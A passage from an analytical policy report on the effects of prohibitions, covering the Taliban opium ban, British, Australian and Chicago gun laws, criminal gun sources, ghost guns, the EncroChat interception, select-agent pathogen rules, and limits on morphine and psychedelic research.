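The Taliban banned opium poppy cultivation in April 2022, eight months after they took power in Afghanistan. The country had been supplying around 80% of the world's illicit opium. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) estimates the crop each year, largely from satellite images. The figures below come from UNODC's *Afghanistan Opium Survey 2025* (2025), with two exceptions. Amu TV (2026) reported the 2022 tonnage, and ABC Color's *Afganistán multiplica por cinco la producción de opio* (2026) gives the 2021 tonnage and all the 2026 figures.

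| Year | Poppy (hectares) | Opium (tonnes) | Value at first sale ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 177,000 | 6,800 | 425 |
| 2022 | 233,000 | 6,200 | 1,360 |
| 2023 | 10,800 | 333 | 113 |
| 2024 | 12,800 | 433 | 260 |
| 2025 | 10,200 | 296 | 134 |
| 2026 | 43,300 | about 1,500 | 525 |

Farmers had already planted the 2022 crop when the ban came, so the first real test was 2023, when the area under poppy fell by 95%. This before-and-after comparison has no second country as a control, but a fall that large in one season hardly needs one. The further dip in 2025 is weaker evidence that the ban worked, because there was also a drought. UNODC nevertheless judged that most farmers were still obeying the ban in its third year.

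The area planted with opium poppy in Afghanistan then quadrupled in 2026. The new crop is still 81% smaller than the 2022 crop. Bjelica (2026) points out in *Afghan Opium Poppy Cultivation on the Rise* that Helmand province alone planted far more in 2022 than the whole country did in 2026. But the increase is the first clear break from three years of very low cultivation. The Associated Press (2026) reports in *UN reports a sharp rise in Afghanistan poppy cultivation* that UNODC considers it too early to tell whether this is a resurgence or a temporary jump.

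The ban looks less effective in the regional figures than in the national total. In the southwest, the old centre of the trade, the planted area fell from about 170,000 hectares in 2022 to 1,300 in 2025. In the northeast it rose from 4,900 to 6,900 over the same years, and by 2026 the region had more than 32,000 hectares, about three-quarters of the national crop and over six times what it grew before the ban. Much of the region's crop is in Badakhshan, a mountainous province bordering Tajikistan, Pakistan and China.

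According to Global Issues' *Afghanistan opium production jumps fivefold as farmers find ways round Taliban ban* (2026), some farmers also hide small plots of poppies in cereal fields or behind compound walls, and others stagger planting and harvesting so that inspectors do not find everything at once.

These tricks could also mislead satellite surveys, and UNODC cannot check the fields systematically on the ground. UNODC noted in its 2025 survey that cumin and poppy look alike from above in northern Kandahar. The Taliban dispute the published area for a different reason, saying that UNODC failed to subtract some 22,000 hectares they destroyed in 2026. If they are right, the true area would be about half the published one. UNODC replies that its estimate already accounts for eradication and that it could not verify the Taliban's number. Even half the published area would be about twice UNODC's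 figure for 2025.

High prices help to explain the return. Opium sold for under $100 a kilogram before the ban and for about $500 in 2026. Its value at first sale worked out at about $2,400 per hectare in 2021 and $12,100 in 2026, though farmers earn less than that because traders keep part of the money. The ban made each field that escaped it five times as valuable. Newsbeast's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that, among the legal alternatives, wheat barely covers its costs and cotton prices have fallen by about two-thirds. Farmers told Bjelica's interviewers about debts and water shortages, and two interviewees had gone to Pakistan and Iran to grow poppy.

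The ban affected poppy fields long before it affected heroin users abroad, because traffickers kept selling from large stocks of opium. UNODC has only recently seen signs that the stocks are running down and that less heroin is reaching Europe. KabulNow (2026), summarising the UN's *World Drug Report*, reports that admissions for heroin treatment fell in 17 of the 19 countries with data for 2024. Admissions may have fallen for reasons other than the ban, and a before-and-after comparison of cultivation in one country cannot separate the effects of those reasons from the ban's.

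No other country has replaced the lost Afghan opium. Myanmar became the largest producer in 2023, with just over 1,000 tonnes, about a sixth of Afghanistan's output before the ban. Substitution by other drugs may be a more serious risk. The 2025 survey found signs of growing methamphetamine supply, and the UN warns that a heroin shortage could lead traffickers and users to switch to synthetic opioids, as happened in the United States.

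The Taliban show that a state can suppress a very large illegal industry if it controls the territory and is willing to use force. Their present ban has already outlasted their ban of 2000, which the American intervention ended after about a year. But it has hurt the hundreds of thousands of farmers and labourers who depended on the crop, and several people were killed or injured in protests against eradication in Badakhshan in May and June 2026.

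### Gun laws in Britain and Australia

The two best-known gun laws are harder to assess, although both countries keep much better records than Afghanistan. Britain banned almost all private handguns in 1997, after the 1996 school shooting at Dunblane. Police in England and Wales then recorded more handgun offences for several years before the number fell. Opponents of gun control often cite that rise as proof that the ban failed or even backfired.

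The recorded rise is an unreliable measure of crime. The Home Office broadened its rules for counting offences in 1998, and police forces adopted a new national recording standard in 2002. Both changes increased the number of recorded offences without any increase in the number committed. Police may also record a realistic imitation as a handgun if nobody recovers the weapon. Part of the rise was probably real, but that does not show that the ban caused it, since the law took guns from licensed owners and most criminals had never held a licence.

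Gun killings are a more reliable measure, but Britain has few of them. In a country with 60 a year, chance alone will often move the number up or down by 15, so the effect of a law that prevented ten killings a year could easily go unnoticed in the first few years.

Australia's 1996 reform, which followed the Port Arthur massacre, mainly banned semi-automatic rifles and shotguns and pump-action shotguns, although it is often described as a handgun ban. The government bought back the banned guns from their owners and tightened licensing, so a before-and-after study measures the combined effect of the ban, the buyback and the licensing changes.

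Gun deaths were already falling before the law, so the dispute there is mostly about whether that trend would have continued without it. A continued fall of 3% a year, for example, would take deaths from 100 to 74 in ten years. If deaths actually fell to 60, the law would then account for at most 14 of the 40 fewer deaths.

Chapman, Alpers and Jones (2016), in the medical journal *JAMA*, found that gun deaths fell faster after Australia's reform than before it. But suicides and homicides without guns declined even more, so the study could not establish whether the law was responsible. Leigh and Neill (2010), in *Do Gun Buybacks Save Lives?*, avoided part of this problem by comparing states. Gun suicides fell further where the government had bought back more guns per person. Gun homicides also appeared to fall further in those states, but that estimate was much less precise.

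The evidence is therefore stronger for suicide than for crime, as we would expect from the compliance condition. Many people at risk of suicide are law-abiding owners who hand in their guns when told to, so a fall in gun deaths can be a real benefit of a law without showing that criminals lost access.

### Why some effects lasted longer

In the cases with the largest early effects, drinking fell by perhaps 70%, methamphetamine use among arrestees by 55% and poppy cultivation by 95%. Researchers chose to study these cases partly because something dramatic had happened, and they are not typical of all restrictions. Prescription laws for precursors had no visible effect on price, and nobody has found a clear early drop in British gun crime.

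How long an effect lasted seems to depend on how quickly someone could replace the lost supply and how easily the authorities could see the replacement. Methamphetamine producers needed only a new source of chemicals, and the price recovered in months. Poppies take a season to grow in open ground, where the Taliban could find and destroy them. When cultivation returned, it was in remote mountains and behind walls. This reading is reasonable but rests on few cases, and the Taliban's willingness to use force may matter as much as the crop's visibility.

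OxyContin is the most instructive exception. The old pill disappeared for good, but the expected fall in deaths did not happen because heroin was already on sale. A government can therefore control a chokepoint completely and still gain little if the people it is worried about have another way to do the same harm.

A temporary effect can still be worthwhile. If a shortage halves hospital admissions at first and the effect fades steadily to nothing over 18 months, it prevents as many admissions as would normally occur in four and a half months. Whether that justifies the restriction depends on the harm and expense it caused, and on whether anyone used the time to do something more lasting, such as expanding treatment.

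## Surveys and market measurements of how offenders obtain banned goods

Researchers have interviewed offenders and studied the markets where they buy to learn which offenders gave up banned goods and how the others kept getting them. A fall in use after a ban does not show either. Most of this work concerns guns in the United States, where federal law since 1968 has been designed to keep guns from minors and people with serious criminal records while leaving them easy for other adults to buy. The best evidence on encryption comes from European police, who broke into phone networks that catered to criminals.

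### Where prisoners got their guns

In 2016, interviewers for the Bureau of Justice Statistics, the statistics agency of the US Department of Justice, spoke to 24,848 prisoners across the country. About 21% had a gun with them during the offence that put them in prison, according to Alper and Glaze (2019), in *Source and Use of Firearms Involved in Crimes*. Those who explained how they got it gave these answers:

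| Source of the gun | Share of armed prisoners |
|---|---|
| Street or underground market | 43.2% |
| Family or friend, or a gift | 25.3% |
| Gun shop, pawn shop, flea market or gun show | 10.1% |
| Theft | 6.4% |
| Other, such as a gun found at the scene | 17.4% |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because some prisoners named several sources. The first row covers people who deal in stolen goods, drugs or illegal guns. Researchers in this field often use "underground market" more broadly, for illegal trade that includes private sales and loans among acquaintances. By that definition, the underground market supplied roughly two-thirds of these guns, although some transfers between relatives may have been legal.

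Only 8.2% had gone to a licensed dealer. Cook and Ludwig, in *Transactions Costs in the Underground Gun Market*, attribute this largely to the background check that dealers must run, which most criminals would fail. But a check cannot stop someone whose record is still clean, and some people who commit homicide presumably owned their guns lawfully until then. Among prisoners who had a gun during a homicide, about one in seven had got it from a shop or another retail source, compared with about one in 24 of those who had a gun during a robbery.

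None of this measures how hard guns were to get, because the interviewers asked only people who had got one. If 1,000 offenders wanted a gun and 600 failed to find one, a survey of the other 400 would still show that all of them had a supplier.

Prisoners may also lie or protect the person who sold to them, and a vague answer like "off the street" makes either easy. About 30% of the eligible prisoners in the sample did not take part, and more than a tenth of those who admitted having a gun gave no usable answer about its source.

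In a smaller, more open-ended study in 2013, a team led by Philip Cook, an economist at Duke University, interviewed 99 inmates of Cook County Jail in Chicago. Cook recalls the interviews as conversations about the inmates' lives with guns in *How Do Criminals Get Their Guns* (2018), an episode of Duke's podcast Ways and Means. Most of the inmates were awaiting trial and had good reason to keep quiet, so the team guaranteed anonymity. Cook, Parker and Pollack published the results in 2015 as *Sources of guns to dangerous people*. Only two of the 99 had bought a weapon at a gun store, according to the Chicago Maroon, the University of Chicago's student newspaper.

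The sample was small, and the sheriff selected inmates for their involvement with guns and gangs (Cook, 2015, *Observations on Underground Gun Markets*), so they probably had better connections than most offenders. The 221 Chicago residents in a later survey of Illinois prisons were also chosen for their involvement with guns. *Key Findings* (Cook, Pollack and White, 2019) reports that 48% had bought or traded for their gun, 14% had received it as a gift and 6% had stolen it.

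These prisoners want guns badly. *Underground Gun Markets in Chicago* (2019) reports that 93% of them said someone had shot at them. In the compliance condition, V is very high for them, so a restriction that failed to disarm them might still disarm others. Yet even in this group, 60% told Cook, Pollack and White that they sometimes left their guns behind to reduce the risk of arrest, so enforcement affected how often they were armed even when it did not take their guns away.

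### The market under Chicago's handgun ban

Chicago banned handguns in 1982, except those already registered. Ten years later, a gang member there compared buying a gun to using a drive-through restaurant. *Underground Gun Markets* (Cook, Ludwig and colleagues, 2007) checked that impression against interviews that co-author Sudhir Venkatesh conducted in two poor South Side neighbourhoods. Venkatesh asked several hundred people, including gang leaders, thieves, gun brokers and young people outside the gangs, about prices and waiting times. Earlier surveys had mostly asked whether guns were easy to get.

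Young gun owners outside the gangs paid $250 to $400, mostly for cheap pistols that sold second-hand on the legal market for $50 to $100. The mark-up on ammunition was even larger. One youth paid $50 for ten bullets, when the same money would have bought a box of 500 legally.

Buyers also had to wait. Of 17 people who made much of their living from theft, only one thought he could find a gun in less than a week. Waits of one to four weeks for ammunition were not unusual.

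Most people outside the trade needed a broker to buy a gun. Brokers charged $30 to $50 and said that 30–40% of their attempted deals failed. Some failed because the supplier had no gun, the two sides could not agree on a place to meet, or the broker suspected that the customer was a police officer. If each attempt has the same chance of success, a buyer would need about one and a half attempts per gun on average.

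Buyers were also unsure of a gun's quality, since sellers discouraged them from firing it before paying. This mattered less to many of the younger buyers, who wanted a gun for status, because a broken gun carried under a shirt is just as frightening as a working one. Poor quality may therefore prevent some shootings without preventing many threats.

Cook and colleagues attribute these costs to the trade being both illegal and "thin", meaning that it has few buyers and sellers. They estimate that the two neighbourhoods, with about 48,000 residents, saw at most 1,400 gun sales a year, compared with at least 200,000 cocaine sales. Unlike cocaine sellers, people who sell a gun now and then cannot work a known corner and build a reputation. This helps to keep the gun market small and expensive, as Caulkins and Reuter described for drugs.

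The gangs mostly stayed out of the gun trade, although they already had customers, staff and territory and could have made it easier for gun buyers and sellers to find each other. Police tolerated a good deal of drug dealing but cracked down on a gang when they found a gun, so the gang's leaders did not want to risk their drug income for a few gun sales.

These findings count against the claim that criminals keep easy access. Beccaria's argument depends on the law being easy to violate, but here people with little respect for the law faced high prices, delays, danger and goods they could not trust. Some of them presumably decided that a gun was not worth the trouble.

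Interviews with people under arrest in 22 American cities in 1996 and 1997 support this. Unlike the prison survey, they covered how people without guns would get one. In Chicago, 21% of 1,194 arrestees had ever owned a gun. Among those who had never owned one but thought they might want one, about 70% expected to need at least a week or to fail altogether, and around 15% thought they could get one within a day. In the other cities the figures were about 60% and 20%. These were guesses by people who had never tried very hard to get a gun, and they leave out the best-connected offenders, who would already have owned one. The cities' samples were also not representative. Still, the answers are close to what Venkatesh heard using a different method.

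### Gangs, relatives and good connections

Many people in these neighbourhoods had guns despite the ban. Of the 190 young people outside the gangs whom Venkatesh interviewed, 116 had owned one, as had 50 of the 57 adult gang members. He did not choose his interviewees at random, so these figures are not estimates for the whole area, but they show that the ban did not cut criminals off from guns.

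Of those 116, about 40% got their gun from a relative, 35% from someone in a gang, 17% from a licensed security guard and only 6% from a broker. The failed deals were therefore attempts by people who had nobody to ask for a gun, unlike most of the young people who got one.

Gang members could borrow guns from their gang for particular jobs, such as guarding a drug sale or fighting another gang. Leaders decided who could be armed and when, and kept most of the youngest members unarmed, because shootings brought the police and frightened customers away. Some leaders reported unauthorised guns to the police, who usually confiscated the weapon without making an arrest.

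As a result, offenders do not all face the same price for a gun. Cook and Ludwig note that some well-connected criminals find guns easy to obtain, while others find them difficult and expensive to get. This is encouraging for a policy aimed at impulsive or isolated offenders, but much less so for one aimed at organised offenders.

Many of the people Venkatesh interviewed had also joined a gang, or stayed in one, to keep access to guns, which was a perverse effect of the ban. Nobody has measured how many people did this or what extra crimes they committed as members, but any full account of the ban's harms should include these effects.

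It is harder to establish whether scarcer guns mean less gun crime. Cook and colleagues compared the 200 most populous US counties, using the share of suicides committed with a gun as a stand-in for household gun ownership. When that share fell by one percentage point within a county, the share of homicides committed with a gun fell by about 0.16 points. The share of robberies committed with a gun changed less, and that change could easily have been due to chance.

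After adjustment for differences such as population and race, the share of homicides and robberies involving guns was about 6 percentage points lower in Cook County, which Chicago dominates, than in similar large counties. Without the adjustment, it was about 8 points higher than average. The adjusted comparison is more sensible, but a result that changes sign with the adjustment is weak evidence.

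### How much the ban itself explains

Guns were hard for criminals to get in Chicago while the city had a handgun ban, but Cook and colleagues do not think the ban was the main reason.

After 1982, the share of suicides committed with a gun fell by 4.3 percentage points in Cook County, compared with 8.8 points in the surrounding counties and 6.0 in the rest of Illinois, where the ban did not apply. Gun ownership in Chicago had been low before the ban and did not fall any faster because of it. This fits neither side's argument well. The ban seems to have disarmed few law-abiding households, perhaps because it let people keep the handguns they had registered, so it is a poor example of a law that disarms only the law-abiding.

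The measure could miss some effects of the ban. Owners might have kept their guns but become less willing to sell them privately, and the ban may have kept licensed dealers out of high-crime areas. But the authors give more credit to the long-standing scarcity of guns and to the police, who confiscated more than 10,000 guns a year between 1999 and 2003. Federal and state law also made it illegal to sell guns to most of these buyers, with or without the city's ban.

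When a city bans something that fits in a car, people can drive it in from elsewhere. Federal officials try to trace guns recovered by police to their first buyers, and they succeeded for just over half of the guns that Chicago submitted in those five years. Fewer than half of the traced guns were first sold in Illinois. About 12% came from neighbouring Indiana, and about 10% from Mississippi, several hundred miles to the south. This is diversion on a large scale, although a trace identifies only the first sale, and some guns will have changed hands lawfully several times before reaching a criminal. Lawful owners also supply the underground market unintentionally, because more than 500,000 guns are stolen in the United States each year.

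This kind of leakage makes a local ban look less effective than a national one might be, and it limits what we can learn from Chicago about bans that cover every nearby source.

Fewer guns reached the two neighbourhoods from licensed shops than distance and prices alone would predict. The shops were a short drive away in the suburbs, and someone with a criminal record could send a girlfriend to buy for him. But only about a tenth of the guns recovered in the neighbourhoods had been bought new in Cook County within the previous three years, and women had bought about a fifth of those. Many residents rarely left their own few blocks, partly because crossing another gang's territory was dangerous.

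Rules on legal sales also seem to affect the underground supply. A study of more than three decades of data on handguns recovered in Boston, described by the Duke Sanford School of Public Policy, found that fewer came illegally from states that limited buyers to one gun a month. After Maryland tightened its gun laws in 2013, 41% of surveyed parolees there thought handguns had become harder to get. That figure reflects their opinions, and there is no comparison with another state.

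British criminals, who cannot get guns from shops in a neighbouring state, appear to pay more. Cook and colleagues cite interviews with 80 people in British prisons for firearms offences, who put the price of a new 9 mm handgun at £1,000 to £1,400. One already used in a crime could cost as little as £150, presumably because whoever is caught with it may be blamed for the earlier crime.

### Home-made and 3D-printed guns

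Someone who can make a gun does not need to find a seller, which could weaken most of the obstacles that Venkatesh recorded. According to *Privately Made Firearms*, by the federal gun regulator ATF, American police recovered and submitted for tracing 1,629 suspected home-made guns in 2017 and 27,490 in 2023. Most of these guns, often called "ghost guns", have no serial number, so officials cannot trace them to a buyer.

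The growth in the number of home-made guns in circulation is uncertain because police have become better at recognising them and many forces do not report all they find. Home-made guns made up about 4% of the 654,064 trace requests ATF received in 2023, so most criminals with guns were evidently still using factory-made ones.

The latest figures are also less alarming than the trend since 2017. The total hardly changed between 2022 and 2023, and it includes devices that make a semi-automatic gun fire automatically, which the law treats as machine guns. Recoveries of those devices doubled to 5,816. Without them, the number of home-made guns fell by about 11%. (ATF's own tables disagree about how many such devices there were, so the size of the fall is doubtful.)

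The fall came in the first full year of a federal rule that has treated kits for home-made guns as firearms since August 2022. Many early home-made guns came from kits that companies sold without any checks. Under the rule, companies that make the kits must get a licence, add serial numbers and run background checks on buyers. We cannot know whether the rule caused the fall without a comparison group, and at least 17 states and the District of Columbia have their own laws on home-made guns.

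Among home-made guns for which police knew the possessor's age, the share held by people under 25 rose from 33% in 2017–2021 to 39% in 2022–2023, and the share held by minors rose from 3.8% to 6.0%. Federal law bars minors from having a handgun without supervision, so this is some evidence that home manufacture gave access to people a licensed dealer would have turned away.

A rule about kits works because kits have commercial sellers, who could lose their businesses. 3D-printed guns are harder to control this way because the printers have many other uses and people can copy the design files, as they copied PGP. In 2021 officers searched the home of a convicted felon in Wisconsin who was making guns with 3D printers and trading some for methamphetamine. ATF reports that police now find printed guns more often, but it gives no separate count.

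The rule's future is unsettled. The Supreme Court upheld it by seven votes to two in March 2025, but decided only that ATF had the authority to make it. In August 2026 a federal judge in Texas, Reed O'Connor, ruled that it violates the constitutional right to bear arms and is too vague. The Daily Record's *Biden-era ‘ghost guns’ restrictions are unconstitutional, judge rules* (2026) reports that his order protects only one manufacturer, Defense Distributed, and members of a gun-rights group with respect to some of that company's products.

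Four days later an appeals court threw out a different ruling against part of the rule. California and a gun-control group had sued because they wanted the rule to go further, and the court held that they had no standing (Clough, 2026, *9th Circ. Tosses Calif. Ghost Gun Suit Over Standing*). The rule still applies to most sellers, but ATF is reviewing whether to change it.

### Phones made for criminals

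Strong encryption, unlike guns, is legal and free, yet many organised criminals paid a great deal for a special version of it. EncroChat sold encrypted phones for about €1,000 each and charged €1,500 for six months' service, so the first year cost about €4,000 in total. According to Eurojust's *Dismantling encrypted criminal EncroChat communications leads to over 6 500 arrests* (2023), a statement from the EU's agency for cooperation between prosecutors, messages could delete themselves, a special PIN wiped the phone, and the helpdesk could erase it remotely if the police arrested its owner.

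These features made the phones conspicuous. French gendarmes began investigating the company in 2017 because its phones kept turning up during operations against organised crime. They found that the company used servers in France, and eventually installed a device that let them read the messages. An estimated 60,000 or more people had used the service, and investigators collected over 115 million conversations.

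The interception ended on 13 June 2020, when the company realised it was happening. Eurojust and Europol (2020) reported a few weeks later that the Dutch part of the investigation had led to 60 arrests. By June 2023, the worldwide total had reached 6,558, including 197 people the police considered especially important.

EncroChat's customers created a chokepoint by all relying on one company, so a single breach exposed all of them. Guns in Chicago came from relatives, gangs, guards and thieves, and catching one supplier exposed only a few buyers. After the breach, EncroChat's customers still had working phones and round-the-clock support, but they didn't know that the phones no longer kept their messages secret.

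Police also shut down Sky ECC, a rival network popular with criminals, in March 2021 and arrested at least 80 people, according to Security Affairs' *EncroChat dismantling led to 6,558 arrests and the seizure of $979M*. The FBI secretly ran its own network, ANOM, so ANOM's customers were in effect buying their phones from the police.

Even if everyone arrested had been an EncroChat user, about nine in ten users were still free three years later. Eurojust describes all the intercepted conversations as criminal, but that can hardly be true of every message that 60,000 people sent, and any lawful customers lost their privacy too. The cases also leave out networks that the police have never broken into, just as the prison surveys miss offenders who have never been caught.

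The police did this without a ban on encryption. They succeeded because criminals had gathered on a few expensive services that hardly anyone else used, so owning one of their phones was a clue. Criminals who switch to the free apps that most people use lose the helpdesk and remote wiping, but they become much harder to pick out from other users.

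## Measured costs to patients, researchers and sport shooters

Lawful users have no reason to hide, so their losses should be easier to measure than criminals' access, but few researchers have tried. The best study covers American laboratories that work on anthrax and Ebola, and even there it is hard to tell how much of the extra cost came from the law.

Losses caused by a ban need different remedies from losses caused by the cost and delay of a licence. Some people also give up things the law still allows, because they misread the rule or fear breaking it by accident. A clearer rule might fix this overcompliance without changing what the law forbids.

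Overcompliance can be rational. The security researcher in the earlier example would lose 200,000 if her career ended. Suppose a legal project is worth 2,000 to her but carries a 2% chance that an honest mistake will end that career. Her expected loss is 4,000, so she drops the project. A fraudster who already intends to break the law doesn't weigh the risk of an honest mistake. Overcompliance therefore tends to raise a, the fraction of lawful use that a rule stops, while barely changing b, the fraction of malicious use it stops. Her employer may be even more cautious, since a university shares the blame for a violation but gets only part of the benefit from her work.

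### Research on anthrax and Ebola

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with microbiology training and ties to a white supremacist group, ordered three vials of plague bacteria by phone. He faked a laboratory's letterhead, but no law prohibited him from having the bacteria, and he pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud. *Pathogen Security* (Morse, 2015) describes how the case led to the first US rules on "select agents", a list of especially dangerous pathogens and toxins.

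The 1997 rules covered only transfers between laboratories. After the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, Congress required laboratories to register and scientists to pass a background check before they could possess or use a select agent. The law works as a licensing requirement for most scientists but bans a few, such as convicted felons, from access.

In 2010 Dias and colleagues published a study in *PNAS* of how the new laws had affected research. They counted papers on the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus before and after 2002, and compared the counts with US research funding. They did the same for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of hospital infections that is not a select agent, to control for changes across microbiology. The paper counts below come from CIDRAP's *NEWS SCAN* (2010), and the last column is calculated from them.

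| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Rise in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | 5.7-fold |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3-fold |
| *Klebsiella* (unregulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5-fold |

The team described this as a two- to fivefold increase in the cost of select-agent research. But *Klebsiella* papers also became about 1.5 times as expensive, which the select-agent rules cannot explain. Dividing by the *Klebsiella* figure leaves a 3.7-fold rise for anthrax and a 1.5-fold rise for Ebola. If the laws caused all of the remaining increase, a fixed budget bought about 73% fewer anthrax papers and 34% fewer Ebola papers than it would have without the laws.

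The rules probably did not cause all of it. Funding for this research grew sharply after the attacks, as the rules tightened, and the team acknowledged that it could not match funding to particular papers. Morse points out that the study did not account for the kind of research funded, or for the rising cost of laboratory animals and high-containment animal studies. Some of the new money may have gone into buildings or into vaccine development that produces few papers. A field that suddenly gets much more money may also have to spend it on less productive projects. Morse also mentions that universities were making scientists charge more of their salaries to grants, but that should have affected *Klebsiella* research as well.

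The field still grew under the laws, with more papers per year, more institutions taking part and new scientists entering, though many of them soon left. The worked example in the section on economic theory counted only the lawful users who stop. Here most of the loss seems to have fallen on people who continued their research and paid more, and that loss should also be counted in C.

Researchers' accounts suggest that much of the burden was licensing delay and paperwork. In *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, Grant reports that some researchers told Elizabeth Casman, who led the *PNAS* study, that their work took twice as long. Lisa Hensley, an Army virologist, told Grant that she waited about a month for clearance to enter a maximum-containment laboratory in 1998. By 2010, new staff were waiting six to nine months to enter the lower-security laboratory where they would train.

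In surveys from 2004 and 2005 that Morse cites, over 20% of select-agent researchers said the rules were affecting their collaborations, and about 40% said they had spent research money on security upgrades. Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues (*Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis*, 2018) heard from people in the field that some institutions had stopped supporting this research and others had cut back on visiting scientists. They spoke to too few people to say how common this was, and found little or no quantitative data on what research or expertise the country lost as a result.

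These researchers had an interest in complaining, but they were not against regulation itself. In another survey cited by Morse, 93.4% of investigators said these agents should be regulated, and they rated the background check as the most effective part of the rules. Investigators who had left the field in disgust were presumably less likely to answer.

There are also signs of overcompliance. Curators reportedly destroyed many microbial collections when the rules came in, although the law allowed them to register and keep them. Morse cautions that the cost of keeping a collection under the rules may have been the real reason, and that nobody knows how many collections were already disappearing for lack of money. Dias and colleagues found that American and foreign scientists wrote fewer anthrax papers together, but only in research that did not involve live, virulent bacteria. That would be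 surprising if the rules on handling such bacteria had caused the drop. *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress* notes that some government agencies working with select agents, including the Army, added programmes of their own that were stricter than the general rules.

Slower research may be justified if the rules keep plague and anthrax away from people like Harris. They did close the route he used, and they let prosecutors charge someone for having the bacteria. Between 2004 and 2010, laboratories filed 727 reports of losses and releases, 639 of which concerned releases. None of the reports involved a theft, and only one confirmed loss occurred in 3,412 transfers. That is a good record on theft and loss, but without comparable figures from before the rules, it is unclear whether thefts or accidents became rarer.

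The rules also leave open some routes to select agents. Someone with some microbiological training can isolate many of them from nature. The FBI identified the sender of the 2001 anthrax letters as Bruce Ivins, who had worked at the Army's laboratory for 30 years and would probably have passed most background checks. According to Wells, Grisham and Parker, in *Trimming tiers*, the government has no mechanism for evaluating whether these policies reduce risk.

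The loss is even harder to measure when research stops altogether, because there are no papers to count. In June 2025 the US National Institutes of Health suspended funding for "gain-of-function research of concern", which could make microbes more dangerous to people, until the White House completes a new policy. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, found no broad agreement on how far such research had directly led to vaccines and treatments. Supporters of the suspension can therefore set v, the value of a lawful use, near zero, while opponents can set it very high.

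### Morphine for patients in pain

Patients who die in severe pain without morphine suffer a much greater loss than researchers whose papers are delayed. The UN's 1961 Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs allows medical use of morphine but requires each government to send the International Narcotics Control Board (INCB) a yearly estimate of how much its country needs. The estimate limits how much the country may import, although the government can raise it during the year.

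Devpolicy Blog's *The inequality of pain* (2018) summarises the findings of the Lancet Commission, an expert group that reported in the medical journal in 2017. Of the 298.5 tonnes of morphine and equivalent opioids distributed worldwide each year, low-income countries received 0.1 tonnes, or about one part in 3,000. The poorest tenth of countries received 10 mg a year for each patient in need of palliative care, while each patient needed an estimated 2,170 mg or so.

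The gap has not closed. High-income countries received about 80% of the morphine distributed in 2021, according to IBTimes UK's *WHO calls for urgent action to end morphine supply inequality*. INCB's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) again notes that access to affordable pain relief remains unequal. IDPC, a network that campaigns for drug policy reform, reports in its blog post *INCB recommends increased morphine production for palliative care* (2025) that consumption is higher in Europe, North America and Oceania, and inadequate in regions including East and South-East Asia.

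Poor countries often lack the clinics, trained prescribers and reliable supply chains needed to deliver morphine. The treaty alone cannot explain the shortage, because rich countries have signed it too and get plenty of morphine. Price alone cannot explain it either, because basic morphine is off-patent and the Commission estimated that $145 million, a small sum for the world, would close the worldwide gap in palliative care.

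INCB (2024) attributed the disparity to national governments' failure to estimate their countries' medical needs accurately. That may be partly right, but INCB runs the system and has a reason to blame others. Low estimates may also result from low prescribing. If hardly any doctors in a country prescribe morphine, officials who base their estimate on last year's use will request very little, which leaves doctors with little to prescribe the following year.

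The Commission named several causes, including neglect of the non-communicable diseases behind much of this suffering and a focus on preventing non-medical use. Doctors who fear addiction or prosecution can overcomply by withholding a drug they may legally prescribe. A rural clinic with one nurse may be unable to meet a licensing rule that a rich country's hospitals handle easily, so drug control and poverty worsen each other's effects.

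Comparing places under the same national law would help separate these causes. By 2017, palliative-care patients in the Indian state of Kerala had a reliable supply of morphine, while most of the rest of India had almost none. But Kerala had both simplified its licensing and trained many more people in palliative care, so the comparison cannot show which mattered more. The evidence supports only the conclusions that drug control contributes to the shortage, mainly through national rules and caution, and that relaxing the rules without training anyone would achieve little.

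Opioid controls have a serious purpose, because generous supply can be very dangerous, as the rise in American painkiller deaths showed. INCB credits its monitoring systems with preventing diversion, though it is assessing its own work. But a country that gives a dying patient 10 mg of morphine a year prescribes far less than America does, and it could supply hospitals with many times as much before it faced the same problem.

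Global totals are a poor measure of whether patients are getting enough opioids. According to UNODC's *Opioids for medical use*, the supply of medical opioids more than doubled between 1998 and 2024, but about a third of the 2024 total was preparations often used in cough syrups. The supply of opioids used only for moderate to severe pain fell by a third between 2012 and 2024. The main treaties did not change in those years, so most of the fall must have another cause, perhaps caution after the American overdose deaths.

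### Research on Schedule I drugs

Drug laws put the tightest controls on substances that officials believe have no medical use, such as LSD, psilocybin (the active ingredient of magic mushrooms) and MDMA (ecstasy). The United States lists these in Schedule I. In a 2013 paper, the scientists David Nutt, Leslie King and David Nichols argued that this reasoning is circular, because the controls make it so hard to study a drug that nobody can show it has a medical use. They called for research exemptions, which two British scientific societies endorsed, according to Imperial College London, where Nutt worked.

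Their best evidence was a comparison with heroin. Any British hospital could hold heroin, because doctors use it to treat pain. To hold psilocybin, a hospital needed a special licence, which took about a year to get and cost thousands of pounds. Only three had one. Heroin is more dangerous by most measures, so the extra burden on psilocybin research did not reflect a greater risk of harm.

Nutt and his co-authors also described the burdens on individual studies. A Canadian team waited more than four years for permission to import MDMA for a trial, even after Canada's health department had approved the trial's design. One manufacturer quoted Nutt at least £100,000 for 100 doses of psilocybin. In an American trial, two people had to weigh a few milligrams of psilocybin every day to guard against theft.

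These examples show how bad the delays could be but not how much research they prevented. The authors chose the examples and wanted to do the research themselves. They said that research with Schedule I drugs had "almost completely ceased", but they had no comparison group like *Klebsiella*. Governments also tightened the rules for all drug trials during the 1960s, which would have slowed psychedelic research anyway. Companies have since run large trials of psilocybin and MDMA while both were still in Schedule I, so the controls made research much harder but not impossible.

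Most of this burden came from licensing, but some of it looks like overcompliance. The paper also describes reluctant funders, hesitant ethics committees and manufacturers that preferred not to handle such drugs at all, though none of them had to refuse. It suggests that they treated a drug's legal status as evidence of how dangerous it was.

The authors knew of no significant diversion of research drugs into recreational use, which is a point in favour of the controls. But the lack of known diversion isn't enough to tell whether the controls worked very well or hardly anyone wanted to steal a few milligrams from a laboratory. A trial that let some laboratories hold small quantities without daily weighing would provide better evidence.

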